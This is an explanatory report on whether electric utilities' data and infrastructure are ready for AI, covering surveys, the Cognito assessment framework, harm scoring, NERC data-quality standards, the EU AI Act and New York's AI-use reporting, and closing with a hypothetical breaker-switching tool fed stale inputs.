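A search found no investigated incidents in which a machine-learning model failed in energy operation because of bad infrastructure data. The five incidents above involved conventional controllers, engineering simulations, equipment records and maintenance procedures. The closest candidates are the badly wrong demand forecasts during Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, but the official inquiry does not make clear which of them came from machine-learning models.

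One explanation for the zero is that utilities have mostly kept AI away from operating equipment on the transmission grid, where bad input could cause an event that leads to an official investigation. If this is the main reason, the zero reflects caution about where to use AI, and the number could rise as companies use it for more critical work.

Another explanation is that such failures happen but nobody identifies them. If operators corrected a bad forecast by hand, there might be no incident to report. Even after a serious event, investigators could fail to find the cause if there were poor records of the data a model received.

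Investigations also take months. NERC and Texas RE published their Odessa report about four months after the event, and the reports on the 2019 oscillation and the Iberian blackout each took about 11 months. A public report on an incident from the second half of 2026 might therefore not appear until well into 2027.

The conventional cases are still useful evidence because the same errors would have reached a learned model, but they cannot show how it would have responded. If its training had included failed sensors, it might have detected that the Florida turbine's voltage and current readings were inconsistent. Or it might have reacted to the false surplus in a way that no engineer had foreseen.

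Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the count of zero without knowing how many learned models are running on energy systems, for how many hours, and how often their inputs are bad. Utilities do not routinely publish these figures, although New York's order to list every use of AI should provide the number of models for that state.

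## What utilities report and how readiness is assessed

Utilities publish little about how their AI models perform, so much of the public evidence about readiness comes from surveys of their managers. These surveys are good evidence of what managers worry about, but much weaker evidence of which problems stop a model from working or make it unsafe.

### What managers say holds AI back

National Grid Partners, the venture-capital arm of the utility National Grid, surveyed 166 utility leaders online between 5 June and 30 July 2025. According to Industrial News' *Utilities get the message about innovation and AI shows survey*, 96% of them called AI a strategic priority, but only 4% said their company had a mature, well-funded AI programme. Forty-two per cent of respondents planned to deploy AI within two years.

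Four percent of the 166 respondents is about seven people. Even if the sample were random, the true share of utility leaders could be from about 2% to 8.5%. The answer also combines two conditions, so a company with a good forecasting model but a small budget would not count. ERCOT uses machine-learned forecasts despite its data problems, which shows that a company can use AI before it has a mature programme.

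The leaders named a skills shortage as the main barrier, followed by data privacy (65%), high costs (64%) and integration with existing systems (39%). Integration is one of the four parts of readiness, and privacy rules belong to governance. Missing sensors and wrong records are not among these top answers, perhaps because they matter less than the other problems or because senior managers seldom see them.

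In March 2025, EPRI launched the Open Power AI Consortium with utilities, universities, national laboratories and technology firms such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. Its survey of members pointed more directly to data, finding that data readiness was a primary obstacle to scaling AI. EPRI Journal doesn't give the sample size, question or percentage, so the result can't be compared with the 39% above. The two surveys may also have reached companies at different stages. A company that has never tried AI worries about hiring people who understand it, while one that has tried to extend a pilot from one district to its whole network may have found that each district names its equipment differently.

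EPRI's survey on uses of AI is better designed. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) describes a list of 260 possible uses in the energy sector. Utilities grade each use by priority, technology providers match their products to it, and both describe any demonstrations. The two groups have separate forms, shown in EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025). Separate forms are useful because a provider may consider its product ready for a job that no utility has yet tested it on.

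*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), whose authors include Antoine Marot of the French grid operator RTE, draws on a survey of 110 experts. It concludes that operators also need to change their research and development environments to develop AI faster and still test it thoroughly. A utility could have excellent telemetry but no realistic copy of its control room for testing models safely, and a survey about data quality would miss that.

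### Where the 95% figure came from

A much more famous figure, from outside the power industry, is that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for utilities from Idaho National Laboratory, repeats it, along with the claim that only 5% of pilot projects deliver lasting value. The workbook cites *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project on AI agents.

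That report covers only generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Between January and June 2025 the team interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences, and reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed projects. It separated general-purpose chatbots from tools built for a specific task.

| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
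|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The famous 95% covers all other organisations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin of the research organisation 80,000 Hours points out that a quarter of the organisations that did run one succeeded. He also infers that the 5% comes from the 52 interviews. If so, two or three organisations succeeded out of about ten that ran a pilot, a sample so small that the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

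The claim changed as it spread, and the confusion began in the report's summary, which says both that 95% of organisations were getting no return and that 5% of pilots were extracting millions in value. On 18 August, Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilot programmes achieved rapid revenue growth, and gave sample sizes two to three times as large as the report's. Three days later, Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) said 95% of pilots failed to deliver any discernible savings or profit. The Idaho workbook repeats both the claim about organisations and the claim about pilots, and applies them to AI in general.

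The later Fortune article says the result resembles previous surveys. The consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots did not reach production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. But the two figures measure different things. A pilot still running after a year has not reached production, but nobody has abandoned it, and it may already be saving money.

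The report offers almost no evidence about utilities. Challapally and colleagues describe adoption in energy and materials as "near-zero", so they had few successes or failures to count. Their definition also excludes the forecasting models that utilities have run for years. The tools in the study used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

The report states that the core barrier to scaling AI is tools that do not learn from feedback, not infrastructure, and it recommends AI agents instead. This makes it a strange choice of evidence for a readiness guide. Wiblin notes that the report's authors work on such agents, so its claim about infrastructure deserves about as much caution as its 95% figure.

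### Gaps that managers cannot report

A manager can report only the gaps that the company knows about. Before the San Bruno explosion, PG&E could have truthfully reported in a survey that it had a record for that section of pipe, even though the record was wrong. NERC found a similar problem at solar, wind and battery plants, where owners' forms and model files often matched each other but not the settings in the field.

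A utility may also have reason to describe its data as worse than they are if it wants its regulator to approve spending on new meters, or as better than they are if it is under investigation.

Firms that sell data services have a simpler interest in stressing data readiness. Mike Juchno, a partner at the consultancy EY, told EPRI Journal that when clients ask for help with an AI strategy, his firm first asks about their data strategy. Guidehouse (2025), another consultancy, urges utility executives to make data management for AI a top priority. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, which sells data for training models, told a congressional committee that data is "AI's oil, gas, wind and solar all wrapped into one" (Trabish, *EPRI's Open Power AI Consortium plans to fuel grid modernization*).

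The advice may still be right. Companies that sell AI software and computing power have the opposite incentive, to get utilities started quickly, and some of them belong to EPRI's consortium. ERCOT's testimony is more persuasive because ERCOT sells neither and would have to do the work itself. It called fixing its data its top priority.

### The Cognito framework

Idaho National Laboratory developed Cognito so that utilities could assess their readiness for a particular use of AI instead of answering general questions about their data. The workbook, which the laboratory wrote with the consultancy ScottMadden, has five steps:

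1. Staff rate how well the utility does a job, such as looking after its equipment, from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimised), and describe the problems AI might solve.
2. They choose a use of AI from a catalogue, which lists the likely consequences of failure and how mature the technology is.
3. They answer questions under six principles: risk management, data availability and infrastructure, investment capacity, skilled personnel, governance and compliance, and clear objectives.
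4. They describe the proposed system in detail and decide whether to build it, buy it or develop it with a partner.
5. They choose safeguards, such as a manual override, monitoring of the model's inputs, and rules about who may approve changes.

A utility that only wants to understand the risks can stop after the risk-management questions in step 3. Otherwise it continues through the other principles and looks for the workbook's red flags. For data, these include completeness below 80%, unknown accuracy, and critical data that would take more than six months to collect. Staff use the answers to decide whether to proceed, close particular gaps first or pick another use. The workbook does not turn the answers into a readiness score.

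The workbook treats low ratings in step 1 (1 or 2) as opportunities for AI to help establish basic processes, which would include a project to repair equipment records. Step 3 could then raise a red flag because the records are poor, even though their poor quality is the reason for the project. Staff would have to ask whether the repair can use better data from another source, as the North Carolina project did when it used voltage readings to find wrong phase labels.

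The catalogue has four consequence levels:

| Level | What a failure could do | Example from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Make work less efficient | Predictive maintenance |
| Moderate | Cost money or worsen service, usually with time for a person to step in | Load forecasting |
| High | Prolong outages or create unsafe conditions | Fault location |
| Highest | Cause cascading outages or endanger people before anyone can intervene | Autonomous grid control |

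These ratings assume a typical arrangement. The catalogue rates predictive maintenance at the low level because engineers review the predictions and ordinary maintenance continues regardless of the model's output.

### A score for harm

Cognito also has a score for the harm a failure could do. Staff rate each of nine categories from 0 (no impact) to 5 (high impact) and add up the ratings. A total of 0 to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high.

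The scores below are illustrative and do not come from the workbook. The maintenance tool ranks transformers by how urgently they need attention. The voltage controller adjusts equipment on a city's local network without waiting for an operator's approval.

| Category | Maintenance tool, routine inspections continue | Maintenance tool, routine inspections end | Automatic voltage controller |
|---|---|---|---|
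| Loss of service | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Length of outage | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Damage to equipment | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of critical data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic cost | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability statistics | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reputation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **9 (low)** | **26 (medium)** | **27 (medium)** |

The maintenance tool's total nearly triples without any change to the software. While inspections continue, an engineer can still find a transformer that the tool ranked too low. If the utility ends inspections to save money, the same mistake could leave a transformer in service until it catches fire. The workbook suggests repeating the assessment periodically, for example once a year. A utility would do better to repeat it whenever someone proposes removing a check that the old score depended on.

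The maintenance tool without inspections scores almost the same as the voltage controller, even though engineers have weeks to question a ranking but only seconds to stop a bad voltage command. The score measures how much harm a failure could do, but not how much time people have to prevent it. The catalogue includes time as a factor and places real-time autonomous control at the highest level. A utility that looked only at the total would treat the controller as a medium risk.

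The controller would be four points short of the high band, which starts at 31. Because it handles no private data and cannot erase critical records, its other seven categories would have to average more than 4.4 to reach that band. Two careful teams could easily disagree about whether four of those categories deserve a 4 or a 5, and so place the controller in different bands.

Adding the category scores can also hide one severe harm. For example, a phone app might tell repair crews whether a line is dead. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the app might score 5 for safety, 3 for reputation, 2 for cost and 0 for everything else. The total of 10 counts as low risk, and the workbook requires its detailed failure analysis only for medium and high totals. A utility could correct this by treating any 5 for safety as high risk, whatever the total.

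These numbers measure what happens after a failure, not readiness, so a controller would get the same score at a utility with excellent sensors as at one with broken sensors. Staff have to examine the data to judge how likely a failure is.

### What each tool needs to know

Staff use Cognito's data worksheet to list every kind of data a model needs. For each one, they record whether the utility has it or could derive it from other data, how many years it covers, how accurate it is, and whether the model could work without it. They also record which system holds the data and how hard it would be to connect. The table applies the worksheet to the maintenance tool and the voltage controller.

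| Subject | Maintenance tool | Voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| History | Do the records include enough failures, and do they show which transformers engineers repaired in time? | Do the training data cover open lines, faults and unusual voltages? |
| Accuracy | Does every oil test belong to the transformer named in the record? | Do the sensors read correctly, and does the network map show the present switch positions? |
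| Missing data | How does the tool rank a transformer with no recent test? | What does the controller do when a reading freezes or disappears? |
| Delay | Do test results arrive before staff plan the next round of repairs? | Do readings and commands arrive within seconds, even during a storm? |
| Integration | Do the laboratory and maintenance systems use the same equipment names? | Can the controller exchange data with SCADA without weakening its security? |
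| Authority | Who checks that someone has acted on an urgent result? | Who can switch the controller off, and what takes over? |

The workbook's 80% threshold does not suit both tools. For the maintenance tool, complete data on 80% of transformers might be a good start, provided that staff know which transformers are in the other 20%. A voltage controller with five sensors would also reach 80% if four worked and the fifth was stuck on one reading, but the stuck sensor could make the controller lower the voltage repeatedly. The threshold also does not distinguish between data missing at random and data missing mainly during storms.

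The worksheet also blurs the threshold, because one of its boxes covers accuracy from 70% to 90%. Data at 75% and 85% get the same tick, although only the former would be a red flag. Even high accuracy does not rule out rare but dangerous errors. A gas company could have correct records for 99.9% of its pipes and still have one of the remaining 0.1% explode, as a pipe did in San Bruno.

### Starting with imperfect data

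Cognito and EPRI both leave utilities some freedom to begin before their data are complete. EPRI's August 2025 guidance defines data readiness in demanding terms, as an architecture that supplies "clean, structured, and governed data" for specific business outcomes. But Matt Wakefield, who co-wrote the guidance, accepts imperfect data as long as utilities design each use around the data's limits.

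Designing around a limit means changing how a tool is used as well as warning users about the limit. Suppose a utility has 10,000 transformers, and 2,000 of them have had no oil test for years. If the maintenance tool fills in an average result for those 2,000, few of them will appear near the top of its list, and a failing transformer among them could go unnoticed. The utility could instead have the tool rank only the 8,000 with recent tests and put the rest on a separate list for testing. It could then benefit from the model immediately without overlooking the transformers that lack data.

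The utility could start by running the voltage controller on local circuits with spare sensors and allowing only small adjustments. That would make the first installation safer, but the utility would still have to install more sensors on circuits with too few before the controller could run there.

EPRI's *A Roadmap to Data Readiness* recommends a similar order, in which executives take charge of data strategy, connect it to business outcomes, build a culture that treats data as an asset, prove the value of AI on selected uses, and then extend what works. John Brady of Constellation Energy says his company chose uses with "high business value and manageable data complexity". One example is a model that detects failing equipment in drone photographs. Such a model can find a cracked insulator even if the company's old maintenance records are poor, but someone still needs to know which pole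 the photograph shows.

*AI for Net Zero* (Clutton-Brock and Witherspoon, 2024), a guide for the Global Partnership on AI, also says that organisations can build readiness alongside early projects. It advises keeping those projects away from safety-critical work.

People who want to fix data first can reply that easy projects postpone the hard work. If ten projects need to match equipment names across the same three systems, each team may write its own conversion table, and each table will go out of date separately. Wakefield himself warns that business units waste effort when they take separate approaches to data readiness. This duplication is a good reason to repair shared records early, especially the names, locations and clocks that nearly every model uses, but a weaker reason to delay a drone inspection model until the billing database is clean.

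### Whether any assessment predicts success

No published study appears to have tested whether utilities that do well on a readiness assessment later have more successful or safer AI. Cognito's workbook does include a case study of a large utility that wanted AI to help plan maintenance shutdowns at its power plants. The assessment showed that the necessary data were scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that the utility's agreements did not permit the ChatGPT-based approach it had planned. The team dealt with both problems before writing any code and finished a proof of concept on schedule.

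Finding these problems early plausibly saved time, though a competent project manager might have found them without the framework. The workbook does not name the utility, and the example comes from people who advise utilities on AI projects. The example also covers only the proof of concept, so readers cannot tell whether the finished tool shortened any shutdowns.

Clutton-Brock and Witherspoon's assessment is easier to test because it produces a definite result. It scores an organisation from 1 to 5 on opportunity identification, human capacity, data, infrastructure and governance, and the organisation must reach the required score on all five to move up a level. Good computers therefore cannot make up for poor data. Cognito's harm score lacks this safeguard. But because the assessment scores the organisation as a whole, a utility with excellent transmission telemetry and poor records of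 its local streets would get a single data score, too low for uses that rely on the telemetry and too high for uses that rely on the street records.

Operators' accounts of their own trials may be more informative. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws four lessons from PJM's experiments and names five needs an operator must meet to deploy AI and keep it running. The paper is based on direct experience, but evidence from one company cannot show which of those needs separate successful projects from failed ones.

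A proper test would need to follow many projects. Suppose 40 utilities complete an assessment before starting similar forecasting projects, and half of them score well. Two years later, reviewers who have not seen the scores check whether each new model beat the old forecast by a margin agreed at the start. If 15 of the 20 high scorers succeeded and only eight of the 20 low scorers did, the assessment would look useful, though chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. Richer utilities might also have better data and better engineers, so the reviewers would need to compare companies with similar budgets and staff.

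Safety would be harder to study than forecast accuracy because serious failures are rare. There are no investigated cases of harm from machine learning to count, so researchers would have to record smaller problems, such as a model using stale inputs without a warning or an operator rejecting a bad recommendation. New York's inventory of AI uses could help them find projects to follow, but they would still need each utility to log these problems.

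If a utility cancels a project because a readiness assessment suggests its data are poor, nobody learns whether the model would have worked. The utility could still run the model in the background, without acting on its output, and compare that output with what later happens. This is cheap and informative for a load forecast or a maintenance ranking. It reveals less about a voltage controller, because the voltages would respond to the existing equipment rather than to the model's commands.

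## Standards and laws on grid data and AI

Assessments such as Cognito are voluntary for utilities, but some parts of readiness are already required by law. NERC standards require North American grid operators to specify the data they need and have a procedure for handling bad readings. NERC wrote these standards for control rooms in general, and they do not mention AI. Most documents about AI on the grid are advisory, and the EU AI Act's main requirements for energy have not yet taken effect.

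### The power to demand data

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. Either body can then enforce them, as FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) explains.

NERC's *Transmission Operator and Balancing Authority Data and Information Specification and Collection* (TOP-003) requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to keep a written specification of the data it needs to plan, monitor and assess its grid. The operator or authority sends the specification to the companies that hold the data, such as power plants and local distribution companies, and they must comply. The specification has to include deadlines, a format, a way to correct errors and, where applicable, criteria for accuracy and availability. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Data and Information Specification and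 Collection* (IRO-010, 2024) gives reliability coordinators a similar power.

Under the standard, an operator that depends on other companies' instruments can demand good data from them. But the operator sets the criteria, so the standard guarantees only as much quality as the operator specifies. Poor data is also a less serious violation than missing data. A company that supplies its data but fails one of the delivery terms, such as accuracy, commits a violation at the lowest of four severity levels, while a company that ignores the specification altogether commits one at the highest.

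Data can also comply with the standard and still be wrong. Specifications must cover the minimum temperature at which a power plant can run, but the reported figure can be the plant's design temperature, a historical operating temperature or the result of a current engineering analysis. A plant with worn insulation could report its design temperature and then freeze at a much higher temperature, much as many units did during Winter Storm Elliott.

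The standards change often. Version 6.1 of TOP-003 and version 5 of IRO-010 took effect on 1 July 2025, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2025). Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas, lists 1 October 2026 as the enforcement date for version 7 of TOP-003. This version adds the data that balancing authorities need to assess whether they will have enough energy in the short term.

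FERC approved the next versions of both standards on 19 February 2026, according to Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*. The new versions add data and settings specific to inverter-based resources, the kind of information that was missing or wrong in the Odessa disturbances. Ontario will enforce them from 1 April 2029, according to *Standards Roadmap Milestone July 2026* (2026) from IESO, the province's grid operator.

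The new versions also require the plant models that operators use to be consistent with those submitted for planning, apart from changes needed for operations. That will remove some contradictions, but not errors that both models share. Finding shared errors requires comparing a model's results with measurements, which FERC's order calls model validation. Model verification only checks the model against documents about the equipment's design and settings. A related standard, MOD-033-3, requires planners to compare their models of the whole grid with its real behaviour at least every 24 months. This comparison could still miss a wrong setting at one plant if no fault has happened nearby.

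The rules for rooftop solar are less strict. Owners of inverter-based plants generally must register with NERC if the plants total at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 megawatts) and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. FERC also wanted data on the combined effect of smaller generators connected to local networks, and another new standard, MOD-032-2, requires distribution providers to supply it. An AI forecast could then use a better estimate of how many panels there are, but it still would not receive live readings from them.

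### What an operator must do about bad data

Two other standards cover what happens after the data arrive. NERC's IRO-018, *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* (2023), requires reliability coordinators to have criteria for judging the quality of their real-time data and a way to show that quality to their operators. Coordinators must also take action with whoever supplies the data when poor quality affects their real-time assessments, which evaluate whether the grid is within its limits now and would stay within them after a failure. TOP-010 sets similar duties for transmission operators and balancing authorities.

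A coordinator's procedure might treat any value that has not changed for five minutes as suspect, including the flow reading frozen at 400 megawatts. The screen would show the reading in yellow, and staff would phone the company that owns the substation. The standard does not set the five-minute limit or a deadline for the repair. According to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016), the drafting team changed the duty to "resolve" data problems to a duty to "address" them because the new wording better matched its intent. The change is reasonable because a coordinator cannot repair another company's sensor, but it lets a coordinator comply while the reading stays wrong for weeks.

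IRO-018 also requires criteria for the quality of the analysis, and a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor during the 2003 blackout. FERC approved the standard 13 years later and had NERC raise the risk rating of the data-quality requirement from medium to high.

Whether these duties apply to an AI tool depends on what it does. The requirement on analysis covers whatever a coordinator uses in its real-time assessments, with no exception for machine learning. If a coordinator replaced its conventional state estimator with a neural network, it would need criteria for judging the network's output and a way to show operators when that output was poor. A model that forecasts next week's demand or ranks transformers for maintenance would normally fall outside the requirement.

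The standard also leaves out tools that read the same data as the operators. It requires a coordinator to indicate data quality to the human operator. A control room could therefore comply by showing the frozen 400 in yellow on the screen while an AI tool received the number without a warning.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest general requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or heating. The Act's definition of AI is narrower in practice than New York's because its introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people, such as an alarm set to go off at 95% of a line's rating.

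The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A machine-learning system that shuts a valve when gas pressure becomes dangerous would very probably qualify, while a forecast used only to buy cheaper electricity probably would not. Many grid tools are harder to classify, such as a machine-learning version of automatic generation control. Its failure could clearly endanger people, but the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are not needed for it to function. This description seems to exclude automatic generation control, because the grid cannot run without it.

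For high-risk systems that learn from data, Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for gaps in the data, work out how to address them, and take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate.

Article 10 could affect models trained on simulations. For example, if a developer trained a voltage controller on the settings that Spain's rules require, the data would not represent the plants that disconnected at lower voltages in April 2025. The developer could argue that it had done its best because plant owners would not disclose their settings. Regulators and courts would decide how far to accept that argument.

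Article 10 covers the data used to develop a system, so it does not cover a sensor that freezes after installation. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their surroundings. The company using the system must also ensure that its input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. A grid operator that receives readings from another company's substation could dispute how much control it has over those readings.

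These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as energy supply. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in service on that date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must eventually comply. A control-room tool that a utility installs in mid-2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 10. But frequent retraining could bring the tool under the Act if regulators considered the result a significant change.

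### Advice from security agencies and the British regulator

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies, including Britain's and Germany's. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as SCADA. The document's four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the particular use, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and safe ways to fail.

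The agencies give advice on several problems that NERC's data standards leave out. They warn that poor training data and changes in the process can make a model less accurate, and they recommend testing and continued monitoring. They also recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent route back into the control network. Xcel's wind forecast was separated in a similar way. The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. Their advice is not legally binding, but a regulator or court could use the document as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

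Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. The guidance recommends clear accountability for AI, risk management in proportion to the possible harm, and staff competent to oversee the systems. It is voluntary, but existing licence conditions and safety laws still apply when energy companies use AI. A British network company could therefore face enforcement for an unsafe switching decision whether a person, a conventional program or a learned model proposed it. Ofgem would judge the result, so it would not need a rule about the model's data.

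This approach lets companies choose their own safeguards. Its weakness is that serious failures are rare, so a company with poor input data could go years without a result that anyone would penalise.

### New York's twice-yearly reports

New York requires utilities to disclose their AI use but has not yet set standards for the AI itself. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), a Public Service Commission order of 17 September 2026 requires utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI and which kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due within 60 days of the order, or by about 16 November.

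The inventories should be much more useful if they state the kind of model, because the commission's definition of AI is broad enough to include old control-room programs. The commission could then distinguish between learned load forecasts, conventional state estimators and customer-service chatbots. According to Utility Dive, the commission's concerns about AI systems include "misconfiguration errors," "functional brittleness," hallucinations, bias and cyberattacks. Brittleness is the most relevant of these to infrastructure because it would include a model that fails when a sensor freezes.

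Neither outlet lists sensor coverage, data quality or errors in use among the required contents. A utility could apparently report that it uses machine learning to forecast demand without disclosing that a fifth of the rooftop panels are missing from its records. Some of this information may appear in the policies and procedures that utilities must also submit. National Grid told The News International that it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance.

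Twice-yearly reports could also reveal gradual changes in how a forecast is used. If a forecast appears as "advisory" in one report and as the basis for starting power plants in the next, the commission can ask what the utility did in between to improve the forecast's inputs.

### One tool under these rules

Suppose a US organisation that is both a reliability coordinator and a transmission operator buys a machine-learning tool that recommends switching actions. When a line reaches 104% of its rating, the tool recommends opening a breaker elsewhere to move power onto other lines. An operator decides whether to open it. The tool uses SCADA telemetry, switch positions, the estimated state of the grid, and battery charge levels from a commercial data service.

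In this example, the tool recommends opening a breaker on the assumption that a parallel line is in service, but that line is out and its status signal is two hours old. If the operator followed the recommendation, the remaining line into a town would overload and disconnect. The table compares the rules for this tool with those that would apply in the EU if it counted as high-risk and entered service after 2 December 2027.

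| Subject | US reliability standards | EU AI Act | Gap in the US standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | TOP-003 and IRO-010 for obtaining grid data, TOP-010 and IRO-018 for their quality | Article 10 for training data, and a duty on the user for live data it controls | Passing quality warnings to the tool, and checking the battery data |
| Testing | Quality criteria only if the tool is part of a real-time assessment | Tests against defined measures before the tool enters service | Accuracy of the recommendations, including with stale inputs |
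| Records | Evidence that the data and analysis procedures are working | Automatic logs, which the user keeps for at least six months | The tool's version, inputs and recommendation |
| Fallback | A real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, by any suitable method | A person who can override or stop the tool | Practice in choosing switching actions without the tool |

The first US gap could cause the accident by itself. The control room may have marked the line's status as old, as its procedure requires, but nobody has a duty to send that mark to the tool. The operator might notice the mark on another screen, but would have little time to look while dealing with an overload. The organisation could add the battery data to its TOP-003 specification if it needed them to monitor the grid, and battery owners would then have to supply them. If it uses the data only to improve the tool's recommendations,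 it would have to rely on its contract with the data service.

On testing, the organisation could argue that the standards' criteria for analysis do not apply, because the tool only proposes a response after the real-time assessment has found the overload. Separate cybersecurity standards govern changes to important control-room software, but they are meant to ensure that the software is still secure after a change, and a secure tool can still recommend opening the wrong breaker.

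The records might be gone by the time anyone investigated. IRO-018 normally requires companies to keep evidence about the quality of analysis for only a rolling 30 days, and operator logs and voice recordings for 90. NERC or a regional body can order a company to keep particular evidence for longer, but only if it knows about the event. Even a complete set of these records might not include the breaker status that the tool received. An expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read". If the operator rejected the recommendation and nothing happened, the organisation might lose its best chance to find the fault.

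The fallback is more reliable, because the organisation must keep assessing the grid whether or not the tool works. Without the tool, operators would still know that the line was overloaded, but they might be slower to find a good remedy if they had relied on it for years.

Even fewer rules would apply if a utility used the tool on a city's local network. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the Department of Energy in April 2024, notes that the legal definition of the bulk power system excludes local distribution. Distribution companies must supply data for the wider grid, but the standards do not require them to judge the quality of the readings they use to run their own networks. The states decide whether to regulate that, and a New York utility would at least have to list the tool.

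### Whether more of this should be binding

The best argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones have a poor record on this kind of data. Solar plant owners had not fully adopted NERC's guidelines before the first Odessa disturbance, and many later missed NERC's deadline for reporting their settings. A grid operator cannot fix this by being careful with its own AI, because the missing information belongs to the plant owners, and only a rule such as TOP-003 can oblige them to supply it.

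Binding rules could also protect operators' ability to take over when an AI tool's inputs fail. In its 2024 comments, NERC supported using AI in grid operations and suggested that it could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. This would help companies that cannot find enough skilled staff, but it would also leave fewer people able to take over from the tool. A company saving money on training has little reason to prepare for that unless a rule requires it.

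Critics of new requirements can argue that existing ones may already be sufficient. The utility company Southern made two such arguments in comments that NERC (2016) collected on the drafts of TOP-010 and IRO-018. It argued that operators already needed adequate data to perform the assessments that other standards required, and that NERC's certification process already checked operators' models and telemetry, so there was no need to keep assessing them. The first argument is weaker for learned models, which can keep producing outputs when their data are bad. The second is hard to accept for any tool, since companies add lines, replace sensors and rename equipment long after certification.

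Delay is a more serious concern. FERC ordered new standards on inverter-based resources in 2023, NERC filed the ones on data and models in November 2025, and Ontario will not enforce the new data specifications until April 2029. A detailed AI rule that took as long would describe tools several generations old. It would also add paperwork for more than 1,800 registered companies, which already keep evidence that they comply with over 100 standards, by NERC's 2024 count.

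Regulators could make the grid less safe if they required complete and verified data before any use of AI. Such a rule would block a learned estimator that could help operators during some failures of the conventional one. It would also block tools that find wrong phase labels, because such tools are useful only where the records are poor. Companies might then keep old software that uses the same bad data but needs no new approval.

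These objections apply much less to a rule about how the tool handles bad data. NERC could require companies to pass existing data-quality warnings to any software that recommends control actions, and to store the inputs behind each recommendation for a year. A company could then use AI with imperfect telemetry, and the rule would not become outdated when the model changed. The rule would probably still take years to come into force. Until then, a utility can put both requirements in its contract with the supplier and ask to see how the tool behaves when a breaker's status is two hours old.
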